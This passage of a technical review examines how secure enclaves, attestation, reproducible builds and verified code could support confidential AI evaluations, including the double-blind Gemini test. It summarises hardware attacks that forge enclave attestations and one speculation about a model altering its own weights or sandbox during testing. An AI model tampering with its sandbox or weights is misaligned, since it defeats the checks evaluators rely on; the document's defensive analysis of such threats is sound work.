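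*Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues, 2026) brings type checking closer to the code that runs. LLVM is a set of compiler tools that translates C, C++, Rust and other languages into a shared intermediate form. That form allows arbitrary arithmetic on memory addresses, so a program could read a secret through a pointer the programmer had labelled public. The paper's model of LLVM code, SIR, keeps public and secret data in separate regions of memory and stops the program if an address calculation crosses from one to the other. A calculation can still overrun its target within a region.

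The example program checks a one-time login code. The submitted code is public and the expected code is secret, so the result of comparing them is secret too. The program has to declassify that result before it can tell the user whether the login succeeded. A compiler pass called SPLITR then divides the program between the enclave and the host. Dividing it to keep the enclave small put 635 instructions inside and needed 53 crossings between enclave and host. Dividing it to reduce crossings raised the enclave to 733 instructions but cut the crossings to one.

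The method also reduced crossings from 393 to 187 in OpenSSL, a cryptography library that, at about 426,000 LLVM instructions, is far larger than any release filter. But a released score necessarily changes the host's memory, so it can't satisfy the noninterference that Nuzzo and colleagues prove for SIREN. The relevant guarantee for the test is SIR's gradual release, which the laundered score satisfies.

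### Policies that change during a run

The 500-question test also needs rules about when information is available. The score should stay secret until the program has marked every answer, because a running total published after each question would reveal all 500 marks. The inference code should be able to read the questions during the run, but nothing should be able to read them afterwards.

Ching and Zhang (2026), in *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy*, present the first type system that enforces such changes under a general policy called dynamic release. A label contains a condition and the level that applies before and after it changes. In their bidding example, S stands for secret, P for public and ¬ for "not", and each bid has the label

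`¬release ? S → P`

The bid is secret until the event `release` happens, and public afterwards. The program switches the event on when bidding closes, and the type checker rejects any line that publishes a bid before then. The same label would work for the score, with an event called `complete`.

Labels can also become stricter. In another of their examples, a shop may read a customer's credit card number until the payment goes through, and then the number moves to a level that no part of the system can read. The parties could label the benchmark this way, so that no later code in the same enclave could use the questions.

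When a label becomes stricter, the policy also has to specify how to treat information that the program has already released. Ching and Zhang call a policy persistent if the program may release the same information again, and transient if it may not. Their example of a persistent policy is a library reader who returns a book but keeps the notes. A persistent policy would let the filter resend a record after a network failure, which gives the recipients no new information.

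Ching and Zhang proved that an observer of a well-typed program's outputs never learns more than the policy allows at that point. They built a prototype as an extension of Rust and used it to check a conference reviewing system and Civitas, an electronic voting system, with minimal added running time. Their language doesn't model enclaves, so an evaluation using it would also need protection against a hostile host, such as JE provides.

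### Checking the code that declassifies

Type systems often leave the declassifying code unchecked. ConfLLVM, a compiler that tracks secrets through C programs, lets programmers put declassifying functions in a trusted part of the program that it doesn't analyse. This makes sense for a large program with a few small releases. In the 500-question test, however, the filter is the declassifying function, so if the checker exempts it, the proof doesn't cover the code that decides what comes out.

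Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, answered this objection in 2008. They also exempt releases from type checking, but they attach a specification to each one and verify it separately. For the test, it could read

`flow pre (marked = 500 and released = 0) & A(m1 + ... + m500) mod score`

The part in brackets is the condition for the release. The program must have marked 500 answers and not yet released a score. `A(...)` means that two runs agree on the value of the expression. `mod score` means the release may change only the variable `score`.

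A program is acceptable if it passes three checks:

1. Everything except the releases passes an ordinary type check.
2. A program verifier proves that the condition in brackets holds whenever the program reaches the release.
3. A verifier that compares two runs proves that if they agree on the sum before the release, they agree on `score` after it.

If a programmer had written `score := m17` by mistake, the program would fail the third check, because two runs can both have a sum of 237 and differ on question 17.

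Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a clinic that sends a patient's diagnosis to an insurer but keeps the doctor's notes private. The clinic may release the diagnosis only if the record is final and is the latest version, the log already contains an entry for the transfer, and both the clerk and the insurer's representative have valid credentials. Programmers can express these conditions as ordinary assertions about the program's data, which existing verification tools can handle. Comparing two runs is more unusual, and it applies only to the few statements that release something.

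Their theorem combines the three checks to give gradual release with limits on what is released and when. An observer's knowledge grows only at a release, only when the stated condition holds, and by no more than the agreed expression reveals.

The specification refers to the values at the moment of release, which would allow laundering again. Banerjee and colleagues therefore forbid any assignment to a secret variable that a policy mentions, so the line that overwrites the marks fails the type check. They admit that this is impractical for something like an electronic wallet, whose balance has to change after each purchase. They suggest defining sessions and having a policy refer to the values at the start of each session, but leave the details to future work. The filter for a single evaluation doesn't need to change the marks, so the restriction doesn't limit it.

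They proved the theorem for a simple language in which each release is a single assignment, and only sketched how to extend it to languages such as Java. They also assumed that nobody can alter the program while it runs. In an enclave, that assumption depends on the attestation. The proof applies to the running filter only if the compiler and the chip preserve the source code's meaning.

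## Does a matching hash show that the agreed code is running?

Both parties can read the filter's source code, but a matching hash shows that the enclave is running it only if someone can connect the hash to that source, all code that affects the score is loaded before the chip finishes measuring, and the report is genuine.

### Rebuilding the program from its source

Attackers have used the gap between source and compiled program before, and *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In 2020, intruders on a build server at SolarWinds, which sells network management software, added code to the company's updates. The source repository stayed clean, so a code review would have found nothing. In 2024, investigators found that an attacker had put a malicious file in the release archive of XZ Utils, a compression package, but not in its repository. Comparing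 hashes wouldn't have protected SolarWinds's customers, because the company would have published the hash of whatever its server produced.

With a reproducible build, compiling the same source always gives the same bytes. Each party can therefore compile the reviewed code on its own computer, calculate the measurement and compare it with the attested one, without trusting whoever built the enclave image. A party can also leave the rebuilding to an auditor. Trask and colleagues point out that one rebuilder who publishes a different hash can expose a substituted program.

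Compilers rarely work this way by default. Many write the current time into the file, so two engineers who compile the same filter a minute apart get different hashes. The result can also depend on the folder that holds the source, the order in which the disk lists the files, or what unused memory last contained. Engineers have to remove each of these influences from the program and from every library it uses. The Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that didn't build reproducibly fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release.

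Signatures are harder to deal with. Some builds sign one component, such as a boot loader, and then pack it into a larger file. Typical signature methods use a random number that must be unpredictable, because otherwise the signature can reveal the private key. The larger file therefore differs with every build, and an outsider couldn't repeat the signing step anyway without the key.

The image for the 500-question test includes firmware, a Linux kernel, the filter and the loader, and all of it has to build reproducibly. A small team can manage this, as Arko and Asad did for Kettle's enclave image with a toolchain designed for reproducible builds. But the model owner can't check the evaluator's marking code by rebuilding it, because they aren't allowed to see the source.

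### Compiling inside an enclave

If one party can't rebuild a program, an enclave can do the compiling and attest to what went in and what came out. The design by Hugenroth and colleagues has six steps:

1. A build service starts a fresh enclave from a public image.
2. A small trusted program in the enclave starts a sandbox.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and the build scripts, and gives the trusted program their hash. The trusted program accepts only one such hash, before any of the project's own code runs.
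4. The build scripts run in the sandbox and compile the program.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the compiled file.
6. The trusted program requests an attestation that covers the enclave image, the hash of the source and the hash of the compiled file, and the service publishes it in a public log.

The sandbox is necessary because build scripts can run any code. Without it, a script could compile a malicious program and then replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a clean version.

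The enclave took 42 seconds to start and lengthened builds by about 14%, or up to 68% with a stricter sandbox. Hugenroth and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler this way, along with some of the packages that Debian had struggled to make reproducible. They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols.

Kettle writes a document that lists the source version, every dependency, the compiler and the hash of each output file. AMD's report has 64 free bytes, and Kettle puts the document's hash in the first 32 and the requester's nonce in the other 32, so the chip's signature also protects the document. Kettle arranges the input hashes in a tree, so a builder can prove that one library went into a program without naming the others. A requester with secret source code can check the enclave's attestation, then send the code over an encrypted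 connection that ends inside the enclave.

An evaluator could compile its marking code that way and keep it secret from the machine's owner. But Kettle has no inner sandbox, which Arko and Asad leave to future work. The evaluator's build scripts would run in the same virtual machine as the program that records the hashes, with less separation between them than in Hugenroth and colleagues' design. This matters to the model owner because the evaluator would write both the code and the scripts.

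Reproducible builds are still needed when builds are attested. The enclave image that does the compiling must itself be built, and outsiders need to be able to trust it, so both papers recommend a reproducible build for that image. The two methods can also be combined by having enclaves on chips from three different makers each perform the same reproducible build. If all three attest to the same file, the file is correct as long as any one of the makers is trustworthy, and the parties don't have to agree on which.

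An attested build is also only as trustworthy as the chip that signs the attestation. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) replaces the hardware's signature with a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned a particular source into a particular binary. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, judges such proofs impractical for whole software builds because the resources they require grow with the amount of computation they cover.

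### Certifying code that stays secret

Even with a perfect attested build, the model owner learns only that the evaluator's program came from source code with a certain hash, and still can't read that source. Imamura's design lets the owner learn something about the code without reading it.

The name of Imamura's system is easy to confuse with *Attestable Audits*, the Cambridge design by Schnabl and colleagues. *Attestable Audits* runs a benchmark on an AI model and publishes the score, while Imamura's system runs code-checking tools on a secret program and publishes their findings. The two are similar in one of Imamura's examples, where the secret is a file of model weights and the published finding is a benchmark score.

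Imamura uses two enclaves, one that compiles the secret source and one that audits it. Each signs a hash of a short list:

```
build certificate: H(h_S, h_conf, m_B)
audit certificate: H(h_S, h_conf, h_aux, audit settings, verdict)
```

Here h_S is the hash of the source, h_conf is the hash of the build settings, and m_B is the measurement of the compiled program. The hash h_aux covers any private material that the audit needs. The audit settings and the verdict are public.

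In the 500-question test, the evaluator would send the model owner both certificates. The model owner would check that h_S and h_conf are the same in both, and that m_B equals the hash of the evaluation code in the rule document. It would also need to inspect and measure the auditing and compiling programs, which Imamura requires to be public. The model owner would then know that the audited code and the running code were the same, without having seen either.

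The private material can be a formal proof. An evaluator could submit its marking code with a proof that the code has some agreed property, and the auditing enclave would check the proof and reveal only that it passed. This is probably the most valuable use of the design, because it would extend the fourth view's guarantees to code that one side can't read. But the property itself has to be public, and if it describes exactly how the evaluator marks an answer, it may reveal the trade secret the evaluator wanted to protect.

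Other kinds of audit offer much weaker evidence. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that nothing went wrong during that trial. The code's owner can also run many audits and present only those that passed, so Imamura advises the other side to specify in advance which audits it requires. A flaw in the compiler or in an auditing tool would also undermine the certificates, because everyone relies on those tools to work correctly.

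The prototype runs inside Intel SGX, checks a Python script for syntax errors, scans it for security flaws with a tool called Bandit, and produces a signed certificate. These checks are much weaker than proof checking. The dishonest marking function that returns 300 or 299 depending on question 17 contains none of the flaws Bandit looks for, so it would most likely pass.

### Code and settings that arrive after the measurement

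The chip finishes its launch measurement before the enclave does any useful work. Hugenroth and colleagues note that the hardware's guarantee about the enclave's contents stops at that point. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins. An administrator could log in after the parties had checked the hash and change the code without changing the hash.

A script causes the same problem without an intruder. Suppose the enclave image contains the Python interpreter and the evaluator uploads its marking code as a Python script. The measurement shows that the agreed version of Python loaded, but the measurement would be the same for any script. In the 500-question test, the loader's hash check stops the evaluator from swapping the script, but it doesn't cover anything the script fetches later. If the script downloads a library when it starts, whoever controls that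 library can change the score. Imamura warns that even a reproducible build doesn't determine which libraries a program loads from its environment at run time.

Settings can have the same effect as code. One option might decide whether "4.0" counts as correct when the answer key has "4". Changing it could turn a 397 into a 402, and so a fail into a pass. Options given to the Linux kernel at start-up can also switch off security features without changing the kernel itself, so Arko and Asad include them in Kettle's measurement.

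The safest remedy is to specify every library and setting in advance. The parties can put them all in the enclave image, or list their hashes in the rule document, and cut off the network before the scripts run so that nothing else can be downloaded. Kettle does a version of this by making all the inputs to a build part of the measured image. Putting everything in the image makes it larger, and any change requires a new measurement.

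A long-running service that needs regular updates can't work like that. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as programs open them and logs each hash. It also feeds every log entry into a protected register that nobody can rewind, so a hostile administrator can't delete entries unnoticed. The other party compares the log with a list of acceptable files. That list can allow a range of library versions to accommodate updates, and can exclude versions with known flaws.

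A log of files doesn't cover code that was never in a file, such as text that a Python program assembles in memory and then executes. A log also doesn't stop an unknown file from running, so the code in it may have read the weights before the model owner notices. For a single test between rivals, it makes more sense to have the measured code block unlisted files, as Microsoft's Parma does with containers, and to start a new enclave whenever something has to change.

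Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help when testing models that are good at hacking. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or the sandbox around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop immediately. A launch measurement can't do this, because it doesn't change afterward. The enclave would need to keep measuring itself, and a component that the model couldn't tamper with would need to shut it down.

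### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The most realistic trial so far ran into the difficulties with both builds and secret code. In their November 2026 paper, Trask and colleagues describe testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on prompts that Google wasn't allowed to see. AVERI ran the evaluation with reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

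The enclave was a Google Cloud virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP. It had one Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with its own confidential mode. Google loaded the weights uncompressed, whereas Schnabl and colleagues had to compress a much smaller model to fit it into their enclave.

OpenMined, the non-profit behind PySyft, supplied the software that coordinated the two sides. Its procedure has five main steps:

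1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
3. If necessary, each party uploads a fake model or benchmark, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
4. Each party uploads its real model or benchmark and its code, and approves the other's code after the allowlist check on any redacted parts.
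5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to the recipients they chose.

Trask and colleagues list three ways their own work fell short of this procedure. First, some of Google's inference code went unchecked. Second, nobody outside Google could reproduce an individual build of the enclave's operating system, because each build takes Google's private signing keys as an input. The operating system was open source, though, and outsiders had validated the process that builds it. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

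These gaps are more serious together than separately because Google owned both the model and the machine. An ordinary enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here, AVERI relied on Google to build the operating system from the published source and to verify the report honestly, even though the enclave was meant to keep the prompts from Google. OpenMined writes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. This is credible for accidental exposure, since the prompts never passed through an ordinary interface that might have logged them, but the evaluation offers much less assurance against a model owner determined to cheat.

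The pilot that Trask and colleagues ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had almost the opposite strengths.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 evaluation with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, which is public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is secret |
| Test material | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts |
| Processors | AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 | Intel TDX and Nvidia H100 |
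| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Code that both sides could review | All of it, including the model's architecture | All except some of Google's inference code |
| Whose services checked the attestation | Microsoft's and Nvidia's | Google's |

In a 2024 pilot, companies that weren't parties to the test checked the attestation. The approval process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of waiting for the computers. But the model and the data were already public, so neither side risked exposing any secrets. OpenMined acknowledges that the pilot didn't reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

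No trial has yet combined real secrets on both sides, builds that both sides can reproduce, and an attestation that neither side controls. Most of the remaining work is engineering. For example, Google could publish builds without embedded signatures, and AVERI could check Intel's signature with its own software.

### Forged and misdirected attestations

Everything so far assumes that a signed report comes from a genuine chip running the program it describes. Since 2025, researchers have broken that assumption on the main kinds of server enclave from Intel and AMD.

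The attacks published in 2025 use a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities, extracted secret data from protected servers with a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted the key that signs Intel SGX's attestations. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took less than 45 minutes. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

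Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the method to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier researchers had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign reports for SGX or TDX enclaves that didn't exist. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so they could run work on an unprotected graphics processor while appearing to use a confidential one. They extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the machine's owner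 already has.

Two attacks from the second half of 2026 are easier to carry out. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a device built from $159 worth of parts, not counting labour and research. Someone has to visit the server once, for a few minutes, to install the device, and the rest of the attack is done in software. On Intel TDX, the attack gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and the chip signed that measurement. Earlier devices for attacking DDR5 memory were easier to notice because they were bulky and slowed the memory down, but DDRop runs at full speed.

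Mior doesn't need a device attached to the memory. XCA's *Mior* (2026), by the attack's discoverers at ETH Zurich, calls it software-only, although the attacker must control a graphics card or similar device. A machine that runs large AI models already has one. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the server. The researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software. Skyfall, a second attack announced the same week, can steal data from AMD's virtual machines, including a disk encryption key.

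| Attack | Enclaves affected | Access to the machine | Cost of equipment | Result for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Under €50 | Exposed secret data from protected servers |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel's attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel's attestation key from an up-to-date server |
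| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | One brief visit | $159 | Forged the measurement in Intel TDX reports |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, shown on one Zen 5 chip | Control of the host software and a graphics card | No special equipment | Forged the measurement in AMD reports |

A genuine report can also mislead its recipient. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which builds attestation into an ordinary encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and with all seven, an attacker could send a client's data to a compromised server while the client verified a legitimate one. Affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. In the 500-question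 test, each party encrypts its upload with the public key named in the report, so only someone with the enclave's private key can read diverted files.

### What the chip makers will and won't fix

The chip makers kept their policy of excluding physical attacks after TEE.fail. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update can't change how existing chips encrypt memory. Designers had dropped some of the protections that older SGX chips offered so that enclaves could use up to a terabyte of memory, up from 512 megabytes. A full repair would therefore require new hardware and a way to provide the stronger protection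 for that much memory.

AMD regards Mior as a flaw to fix because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile BIOS. The company lists corrected firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the platform firmware for it in December. The researchers showed the attack on one Zen 5 processor. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable but couldn't test them.

Once the Mior fix reaches their server, the evaluator and the model owner can reject reports from earlier firmware versions. That won't protect them against TEE.fail, because Chuang and colleagues stole the key from a fully updated machine.

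### When one rival houses the machine

Suppose the model owner keeps the server for the 500-question test in its own building and has extracted the chip's attestation key. It can write a report containing the agreed measurement, the hash of the rule document, the evaluator's nonce and the hash of a public key it made itself. All four of the evaluator's comparisons match, so the evaluator encrypts its 500 questions with the model owner's public key and sends them. Even if the filter was carefully reviewed, the model owner can then invent a score of 450 without running it and sign a record that passes the six comparisons at the end.

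Few outsiders could bring the right equipment to a server in a guarded data centre unnoticed. A rival that houses the server already has access, so it can take weeks, practise on identical servers, and remove the equipment before anyone visits. The makers' decision to exclude physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud company with a reputation to protect. But when a rival houses the server, that decision excludes the attacker the other side has most reason to fear.

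Imamura proposes a neutral host with nothing to gain from helping either side, and suggests cloud companies as natural candidates because they guard their buildings and often keep the locations secret. This works for two companies that use a third company's cloud, but it wouldn't have applied to the Gemini evaluation, where the cloud company was a party. A neutral host is also harder for states to find, since every data centre is on some country's territory. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legal compulsion among the ways an attacker could get to a server, along with bribing technicians and tampering during delivery.

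Even with a neutral site, the parties need to keep a list of the individual processors there and reject reports from all others. If they accepted a report from any genuine chip, the model owner could extract a key from one of its own servers, intercept the evaluator's connection to the neutral site and answer with a forged report. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list, and several blockchain projects that depend on enclaves have started to introduce one.

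Inspection can make a site more acceptable when neither side fully trusts it. Engineers from both parties could open the server, look for extra hardware around the memory, and seal the case. But DDRop is small and takes only minutes to install, so an inspection does little good unless someone watches the machine until the test ends. Inspectors also can't tell whether someone extracted the key before the inspection, since the chip looks the same afterwards. To guard against that, the parties could pick the processor at random from stock that neither had handled, and keep it under joint watch from then on.

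Using hardware from several makers protects a build well, because an attacker would have to forge a matching attestation from every maker. The source is usually open, so the only danger is a wrong result. An evaluation also has secrets to protect. If the parties run the test on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, a cheat would have to forge both reports to falsify the score, but could steal the questions by breaking either machine. The two makers' weaknesses aren't independent, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both. A model can also give slightly different answers on different hardware, so scores of 237 and 238 wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had cheated.

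Two companies can reasonably rely on a reproducible enclave image, a cloud that neither owns, and a list of approved processors. Rival states would also need joint custody of the machine, and they would still have to trust the chip's maker. If they can't agree on a maker, they need a design that doesn't require a processor that both sides trust.

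## Does a proof about the filter hold for the running enclave?

On the fourth view, the parties accept the filter because a proof about its source code shows that the record depends on the 500 marks only through their sum. But the enclave runs machine instructions compiled from that source, alongside a Linux kernel and a graphics driver, on a processor whose firmware set the enclave up. On that machine, the filter must behave as the proof describes, and nothing may leave by a route that bypasses it. A flaw in a lower layer can break either requirement while the proof about the source stays valid.

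### The filter's machine code

A compiler can remove a protection in the source code. If the filter overwrites the marks with zeros before it exits, an optimising compiler may delete that step, because nothing in the program reads the zeros. The parties can use a compiler with a correctness proof, such as CompCert for C, or prove their property directly about the compiled machine code.

Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues (2015), in *Moat*, proved properties of machine code for Intel's SGX. Their tool takes an enclave's instructions and a list of its secrets, and tries to prove that nothing the host can see depends on those secrets:

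1. It translates each instruction into a formal language that states how the instruction changes memory and registers.
2. Before each instruction that reads memory, it lets the host replace everything outside the enclave with values of the host's choosing. Sinha and colleagues proved that this covers the other hostile actions in their model, such as interrupting the enclave or altering page tables.
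3. It labels each register and memory location according to whether the contents depend on a secret. A theorem prover then has to show that the program never writes a secret-dependent value outside the enclave.

If the proof fails, Moat produces an execution that shows the leak. In one example, an enclave copies an encrypted secret to outside memory, but the number of bytes to copy is also stored in outside memory. The host can increase that number and receive whatever lies next to the secret, including a key. A release filter would have the same bug if it read the record's length, 68 bytes, from outside memory, however carefully the parties had designed the record's format.

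| Program | Instructions | Time to prove | Annotations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notary that numbers documents in order | 147 | 3.2 seconds | 2 |
| One-time password client | 188 | 9.9 seconds | 4 |
| Encrypted instant messaging | 251 | 7.8 seconds | 7 |
| Query on an encrypted database | 575 | 55 seconds | 9 |

The query is the closest of these programs to a filter that adds up marks, because it adds up amounts from selected rows. The filter would probably compile to a few hundred instructions too.

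Moat doesn't cover physical tampering, timing or patterns of memory access. It assumes that the processor, the cryptographic library and its own tools work correctly, and that an attacker can't hijack the order in which the enclave's instructions run. The bigger problem for the 500-question test is that Moat skips any output the programmer has labelled as declassified. In the case studies, those outputs were mostly encrypted messages, which a separate protocol checker had already found safe. In the filter, the declassified output is the score. Moat could show that nothing else in the record depends on the marks, but the parties would need another proof, about the same instructions, that the score field equals the sum of the marks.

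### Code that shares the enclave with the filter

The evaluation code is far too large for Moat. *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions* (Sinha, Costa and colleagues, 2016) put Moat's limit at a few hundred instructions and proposed proving a simpler property called information release confinement. A program with this property may compute anything inside the enclave, but can produce output only through an encrypted channel.

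In the /CONFIDENTIAL design, the enclave consists of an application and a small library that contains the channel's `send` function. As in Deflection, an untrusted compiler inserts safety checks into the application. The /CONFIDENTIAL verifier then examines the compiled application one procedure at a time. It must prove that the application writes only to its own memory, never reads the library's memory, and enters the library only through its official functions.

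| Program | Code size | Checks proved | Checks left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserUsage | 14 KB | 2,125 | 6 |
| IoVolumes | 17 KB | 2,391 | 2 |
| Revenue | 18 KB | 1,534 | 3 |
| lbm | 38 KB | 1,192 | 0 |
| astar | 115 KB | 6,468 | 2 |
| bzip2 | 155 KB | 10,287 | 36 |

The first three programs analyse business data and the others are standard benchmarks. The verifier proved almost every check in under 20 seconds. It timed out after 30 minutes on about 0.2% of them, and raised four false alarms, all in UserUsage. Only lbm passed every check, which took about three hours on a 12-core machine. A single unproved write is enough for a leak, and a hostile author could put the leak in a procedure too complicated for the verifier, so rivals would have to reject any program with even one unproved check.

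This theorem wouldn't protect the model owner as it stands, because an encrypted message can contain anything, including weights, and the evaluator would hold the key. Sinha and colleagues also left the proof of `send` to future work and excluded side channels and covert channels. The division into two parts is still useful if the parties replace the library with the release filter. The unread evaluation code could then run in the same enclave as the filter without being able to alter it, and could write outside the enclave only through the filter.

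### The platform under the enclave

Both tools assume that the processor isolates the enclave. Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues examined this assumption in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (2017). They defined the Trusted Abstract Platform, an idealised machine with operations for creating, entering, leaving and attesting enclaves. They proved that, on this machine, a hostile operating system can affect an enclave only through the enclave's inputs and can learn only what the model lets it observe. They also proved that the measurement identifies the program that started.

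Next they wrote models of SGX and of Sanctum, a research processor from MIT, and tried to prove that every operation on each model matches one on the ideal platform. They succeeded for Sanctum, but for SGX the proof holds only if the host doesn't observe the cache or the page tables, because both reveal which parts of memory an enclave is using. The models and proofs total 9,085 lines, and the prover checks them in 260 seconds.

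These proofs are about models. The SGX model follows Intel's programming manual, leaves out memory encryption, and assumes that the chip computes the measurement correctly. Subramanyan and colleagues say that verifying real implementations remains an important challenge. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) also uses a model, in this case of the messages between a virtual machine and AMD's firmware. It covers attestation, key derivation and moving a running machine between servers, and checks properties such as secrecy and freshness. The results don't apply if the firmware or the underlying hardware behaves differently from the model.

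*Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) avoids part of this problem by moving enclave management out of the chip. SGX manages enclaves in microcode and silicon that outsiders can't inspect, whereas Komodo uses a small program called a monitor, written in ARM assembly language. A machine-checked proof covers the monitor's code. The hardware still has to isolate memory, supply random numbers and provide a root of trust for attestation.

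The main theorem is noninterference between an enclave and an operating system that colludes with a second, malicious enclave. It needs four exceptions, which cover the following information:

- the type of interrupt or error that stopped the enclave
- the fact that the enclave made an exit call
- the value that the enclave chose to return
- the memory pages that the enclave allocated or freed

The enclave would release the score through its return value, and Ferraiuolo and colleagues explicitly don't prove that an enclave uses that value safely. A proof about the monitor therefore doesn't replace a proof about the filter, and the parties need both.

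Komodo also provides evidence against the first view, which relies on careful reading. Its developers had earlier written an unverified monitor of about 950 lines, and the proof work exposed critical security bugs in it. One function took two memory pages and checked that both were free, but nobody had considered that a caller might pass the same page twice. Two engineers reading a short release filter could miss a similar bug.

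The verified version of Komodo still had bugs when the team ran it. All were in trusted code or in parts that the specification didn't fully describe, such as the program that printed the assembly instructions and the processor's cache settings. The prototype board also lacked the memory isolation that Komodo requires, so that machine wasn't secure against a hostile operating system.

In *VeriSMo*, Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) verified a security module that runs inside AMD's confidential virtual machines, at a higher privilege level than the operating system. The module is written in Rust, and the proofs cover correct behaviour, memory safety and information flow. According to the project's slides, *VeriSMo* (2024), it has more than 8,000 lines of executable code, which a 128-core computer verifies in three minutes. Of the platform proofs, this is the most directly useful for the 500-question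 test, because cloud companies already rent out this type of enclave. The proofs don't cover the Linux kernel above the module or AMD's firmware below it.

### A proof that reaches the circuit

A complete proof already exists for a small device. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents Parfait, a framework for verifying hardware security modules, which are single-purpose devices that hold a secret key and use it for tasks such as signing certificates. The proof shows that everything visible on the device's digital wires in every clock cycle reveals no more than a short specification allows.

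The definition compares two situations. In one, an attacker is connected to the real device and can send it any signals. In the other, the attacker is connected to an emulator, which doesn't have the device's secrets and can only query the specification. If the emulator can always reproduce the real device's signals, including their timing, those signals can't contain anything beyond what can be learned from querying the specification.

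One proof of this for a whole device would be unmanageable, so Parfait uses five descriptions of the device:

1. the specification
2. an implementation in a language designed for proofs
3. a C program
4. assembly code
5. the complete circuit, with the software in its memory

Each description must reveal no more than the one before it, so that the circuit reveals no more than the specification. Verified compilers handle the steps from the second description to the fourth.

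For the device that signs certificates, a 40-line specification covers 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. After verifying its applications on one processor, the team verified one of them on a second processor in two more developer hours. A computer checked the separate proofs, but not the written argument that connects them.

Checking the circuit catches leaks that a proof about source code would miss. On one common ARM chip, multiplication takes longer for some numbers than others, so cryptographic code that appears to run in constant time could still reveal its key.

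Parfait can't yet handle the fast Intel and AMD processors that run instructions out of order, so it can't verify the server that runs the model. It also excludes physical attacks such as measuring power use. But the parties could put the filter on a separate, simple chip and make that chip the only connection out of a sealed server. The filter's specification would probably be shorter than 40 lines. The parties would still have to trust that the factory built the circuit described in the Verilog file, and that the server sent the chip a true score.

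### Hardware that blocks unapproved releases

*KingsGuard* instead lets the enclave's code contain bugs and has the processor stop the resulting leaks. Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues (2026) built it into a small processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set.

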